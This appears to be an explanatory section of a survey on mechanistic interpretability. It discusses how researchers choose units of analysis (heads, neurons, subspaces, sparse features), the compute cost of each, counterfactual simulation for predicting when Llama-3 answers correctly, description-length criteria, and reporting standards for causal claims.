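### Purpose and search cost

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) survey the *mediators* that researchers have used to explain neural networks, where a mediator is anything between input and output that carries part of the input's effect. They conclude that the best kind of mediator depends on the goal, because each has its own drawbacks.

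| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer or block | There are few to test, so even slow methods are affordable | Holds many features at once, so it shows where information is but not how the network uses it |
| Attention head | Easy to list, and can capture relations between words | Almost always has several roles, and other heads may compensate when one is removed |
| Single neuron | Fine-grained, and the list is finite | Often responds to unrelated inputs |
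| Group of neurons | Can capture a concept spread over several neurons | A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups |
| Subspace found by rotation | Can isolate a variable that no group of neurons isolates | Needs a hypothesis, labelled examples or a lot of computing |
| Single direction, such as a sparse autoencoder feature | Often stands for one readable concept | There are infinitely many candidates, and the result depends on how the search was trained |

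The verdict on neurons is out of date. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any single number in an activation vector, including the numbers an MLP block outputs. Arora and colleagues later found that these output numbers are a far worse choice than the block's hidden units.

Testing a network's parts takes much more compute as the level of detail increases. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 156 components in GPT-2 small, 10,296 edges, and 658,944 edge-and-channel pairs when each edge has 64 possible communication channels. If testing each part took a separate run of a hundredth of a second, one prompt would take 1.6 seconds for the components, under two minutes for the edges and almost two hours for the channels. Testing groups of parts takes even more runs. GPT-2 small has 36,864 hidden MLP units, so testing them one at a time takes 36,864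 runs, but testing every pair takes about 679 million. Gradient methods avoid these separate runs, but Mueller and colleagues caution that they are not always accurate.

Mueller and colleagues recommend different units for three goals. Researchers who only want to know where a behaviour happens can search heads or layers. Those with a definite algorithm in mind should look for its variables in rotated subspaces. Those with no hypothesis can start from features, but then have to label them. A search guided by a hypothesis can miss the variables the network uses, as happened with a network trained on the board game Othello. One team looked for a board representation that marked each piece as black or white. Another later found that the network marks each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the labels change with every turn.

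Knowing the purpose of an explanation rarely settles which unit to use, though. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that the best place to edit a fact is not necessarily where swaps show that the fact matters. Mueller and colleagues also report little evidence on which unit works best for which application. One exception is a comparison in which removing sparse features was significantly more effective than removing neurons. Among the levels they compared, Li and Subramani found none at which circuits were both consistent across examples and specific to their task.

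Researchers can justify a level of detail by its purpose most convincingly when the intended action applies to a particular kind of unit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, scores individual neurons and attention-head channels because its other modules prune, compress and fine-tune those same units. With only a score for a whole block, a user could not tell which of its neurons to prune.

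### Predicting when a model will be right

A level of detail is better justified if it helps with inputs that researchers didn't use to find it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether variables located by interchange interventions can predict when a language model will answer correctly.

They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks: the price question from the Alpaca study, the indirect object task, naming a city's country, multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to hide any knowledge of Harry Potter. They located each task's variables with distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the method, for example by using another currency or adding typos. The ten changes lowered the model's accuracy by between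 1 and 27 percentage points. Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a new prompt and record the part that holds the variable.
2. Copy that part into runs on several ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. Count how often the resulting answers match the algorithm's predictions.
4. Treat a high share of matches as a sign that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

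Suppose that in the new prompt Li Bai and Du Fu are working together and Li Bai gives something away, so the recipient is the second name. If we copy the variable for this position into a run on "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a pen to", the answer should change from "Anna" to "Tom". If such swaps keep failing, the model probably did not compute the position for the Chinese names, and we should doubt its answer to the new prompt.

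Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence in its own answer and with a *probe*, a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of four variants.

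| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price question, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City's country, different examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

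Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings and scored 13.84% higher on average than the earlier methods. The methods were closer on unchanged prompts, and the probe did better on the price question (0.955 against 0.907), so a classifier can do as well as counterfactual simulation on unchanged prompts and still do worse when the inputs change.

Huang and colleagues took one algorithm per task from earlier studies, so their experiment did not compare levels of detail. Their results favour variables that the model uses over activations picked by rule of thumb, but do not show that two price checks describe the model better than one. Showing that would require running the same test with several algorithms for one task. The exam questions come closest to testing a very coarse description, because they cover 57 subjects and the algorithm has a single variable for the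 position of the right option. On unchanged questions, this variable predicted slightly worse than confidence did (0.785 against 0.810).

To help choose between two alignments that pass the swap test equally well, Huang and colleagues recommend comparing how well each predicts whether the model's answer will be right. Some subspaces in early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy but were weak predictors of correctness, probably because the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

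### The length of the description

Researchers may also prefer an explanation because it is short. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this idea to sparse autoencoders. It measures an explanation's length in the bits needed to transmit it, and follows the *minimal description length* principle of choosing the shortest description that solves the task, here within a set error.

A short description can have several variables. Suppose the equality task uses ten possible objects instead of zeros and ones, and we write every rule as a table with one entry for each combination of its inputs.

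| Hidden variables | Entries in the tables | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | C from four objects: 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 | 10,000 |
| B1 | B1 from the first pair: 10 × 10 = 100; C from B1 and the second pair: 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 | 300 |
| B1 and B2 | B1: 100; B2: 100; C from B1 and B2: 2 × 2 = 4 | 204 |

Leaving out B2 makes the description longer, because the rule for C then has to list all hundred second pairs twice, once for each value of B1. Adding a poorly chosen variable can also make it longer. If the only hidden variable is D, which records whether the relations match, D's table needs 10,000 entries and C's needs two more, so the model is longer than one with no hidden variables.

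The ranking depends on the inputs and on the language in which we write the rules. With only two objects, the totals are 16, 12 and 12, so B2 saves nothing. If "A1 equals A2" counts as a single step, all three models need three comparisons.

The count leaves out where the network stores each variable, which a full explanation must also include. In the hand-built network this takes a few words, because B2 corresponds to two units. In a language model, specifying one direction in a layer of 4,096 dimensions takes 4,096 numbers, far more than the 96 entries that B2 saves. Whether B2 is worth including may then depend on how many other behaviours use the same direction.

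The tolerated error matters too. Of the 10,000 inputs, 100 have two equal pairs and 8,100 have two unequal pairs, so the right answer is "yes" 82% of the time. A researcher who accepts an 18% error rate can replace the whole algorithm with "always answer yes". Brevity is useful for ranking explanations that have already passed a strict test on interventions, but it can't replace that test. The compact proofs for permutation networks tie brevity more closely to the quality of an explanation, because a good explanation there has to shorten the work of guaranteeing the network's accuracy.

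Counting bits can lead to a different choice of features than counting active latents. In the example of three colours and three shapes, naming a colour and a shape takes log₂3 + log₂3 = 3.17 bits, the same as naming one of the nine compounds (log₂9). But the dictionary of separate colours and shapes has six directions to transmit instead of nine, so counting bits favours it, whereas the sparsity penalty favours the compounds.

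### Inherited levels and the question behind a claim

Many studies give none of these reasons. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) write that researchers typically choose the level of abstraction arbitrarily, for instance by following previous studies, and do not examine the consequences. Their example is the assumption that single neurons represent readable concepts, which many researchers later replaced with the assumption that directions represent them. Vilas and colleagues do not count how many studies fit this description.

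Some researchers openly take their level of detail from earlier work. Huang and colleagues say they adopted algorithms that others had proposed and verified. Haider and colleagues justify searching below the level of heads and blocks by citing earlier findings that heads mix unrelated functions. Software can also influence the choice. By default, *CircuitKIT* uses "neuron" to mean a number in an MLP block's output, partly because this puts attention and MLP parts on the same footing and partly because it takes less compute. Mueller and colleagues note that TransformerLens, a popular library, makes it easy to intervene on neurons and layers and so encourages work on them, while pyvene was designed for finding subspaces.

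Following convention makes results easier to compare, but it also spreads mistakes, as the long use of MLP output numbers did. Vilas and colleagues recommend choosing parts by how well they match the steps of a plausible algorithm. Neuroscientists had long suspected that the brain cuts speech into segments. To study how, they found it more useful to look at the rhythms of groups of neurons than at the wiring between individual cells.

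Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should first state the causal question they want to answer. That means naming the exact quantity they want to measure (the *estimand*), the interventions that would measure it, and the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. They sort questions into three rungs, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a model that refuses harmful requests, we can ask:

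- whether some activations go together with refusal (association);
- whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses (intervention);
- whether the model would have refused one particular request if those activations had been different (counterfactual).

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not support claims on a higher rung. For example, a probe can detect refusal even if the model does not use the information the probe detects, and in that case the probe may fail on new inputs.

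Listing the explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish helps show what level of detail it supports. Suppose that swaps locate a two-dimensional subspace that controls an answer. Rotating the axes within that subspace changes neither the subspace nor the swaps, so the evidence supports a claim about the subspace but not a label for each axis. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the precision needed depends on the purpose. Sorting texts into two classes works after any reversible linear map of the activations, steering a model may need only the right subspace, and editing knowledge needs the individual coordinates. They leave the minimum precision for each purpose to future experiments.

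In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often the wording goes beyond the evidence. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could suggest a higher rung of the causal ladder than the method supports. This figure is uncertain because a language model made the main judgments, with human oversight, and when seven models repeated the task with a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. The researchers also treat the word "encodes" inconsistently. The pilot counts it as a counterfactual claim, so "the model encodes X" overstates the result of a probe by two rungs, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association.

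Neel Nanda and colleagues took a more pragmatic view in 2025, proposing that researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal and judge methods by their success on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on the task but fail on the goal. Their reply is strongest when the real inputs will differ from the test inputs, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Someone who will use a method only on inputs like those already tested has less need to know which explanation is right.

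### What a report should state

The checklist by Joshi and colleagues covers the quantity measured, the rung of the method and of the claim, the alternatives not ruled out, the robustness tests and the scope, but not how researchers chose their units. For others to judge a level of detail, a report should also state the units, which of their values it treats as the same, the coordinates, the inputs and interventions tested, and the parts left out. It should include at least one finer and one coarser description, because a single level can hide how much the result depends on it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes this point about circuit tests, where only the edge-level test shows that an apparently faithful circuit is one of many.

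The table applies these items to an example, the price circuit that Huang and colleagues located in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The circuit's algorithm is the one Wu and colleagues tested on Alpaca, with two yes-or-no checks, one against each price.

| Item | Price circuit |
|---|---|
| Units | The residual stream at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price, around layers 8–10 for the lower check and 11–12 for the upper check |
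| Values treated as the same | All amounts on the same side of a price: with an upper price of $8.55, the upper check does not distinguish $2 from $8.54 |
| Coordinates | A learned rotation, so the search can find only linear subspaces |
| Inputs | One question template with prices from 0 to 20; the alignment was trained on prompts that the model answered correctly; tests of prediction also used another currency and typos |
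| Interventions | Interchange interventions on one check at a time |
| Parts left out | Everything else in the residual stream, and the heads and MLP blocks that compute the checks |
| Coarser description | None reported for Llama, though the Alpaca study tested the lower check alone |
| Finer description | None reported |

The missing finer description is worth testing. A second rotation inside each subspace could show whether the subspace holds the result of a comparison or the numbers being compared, as it did for the two words in BERT. Huang and colleagues also noticed that the model may take a shortcut, answering "no" as soon as the lower check fails without making the upper check. If it does, the upper check needs a third value, "not made", which the circuit above merges with the other two.

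We can test this with a lower limit of $1.30 and an upper limit of $8.55. We use $9.50 as the base, which passes only the lower check, and $0.90 as the source, which passes only the upper check. If we copy the result of the upper check from the source, the circuit with two yes-or-no checks predicts that the answer will change from "no" to "yes". If the model never made the upper check for $0.90, there is no "true" result to copy, and the swap should often fail.
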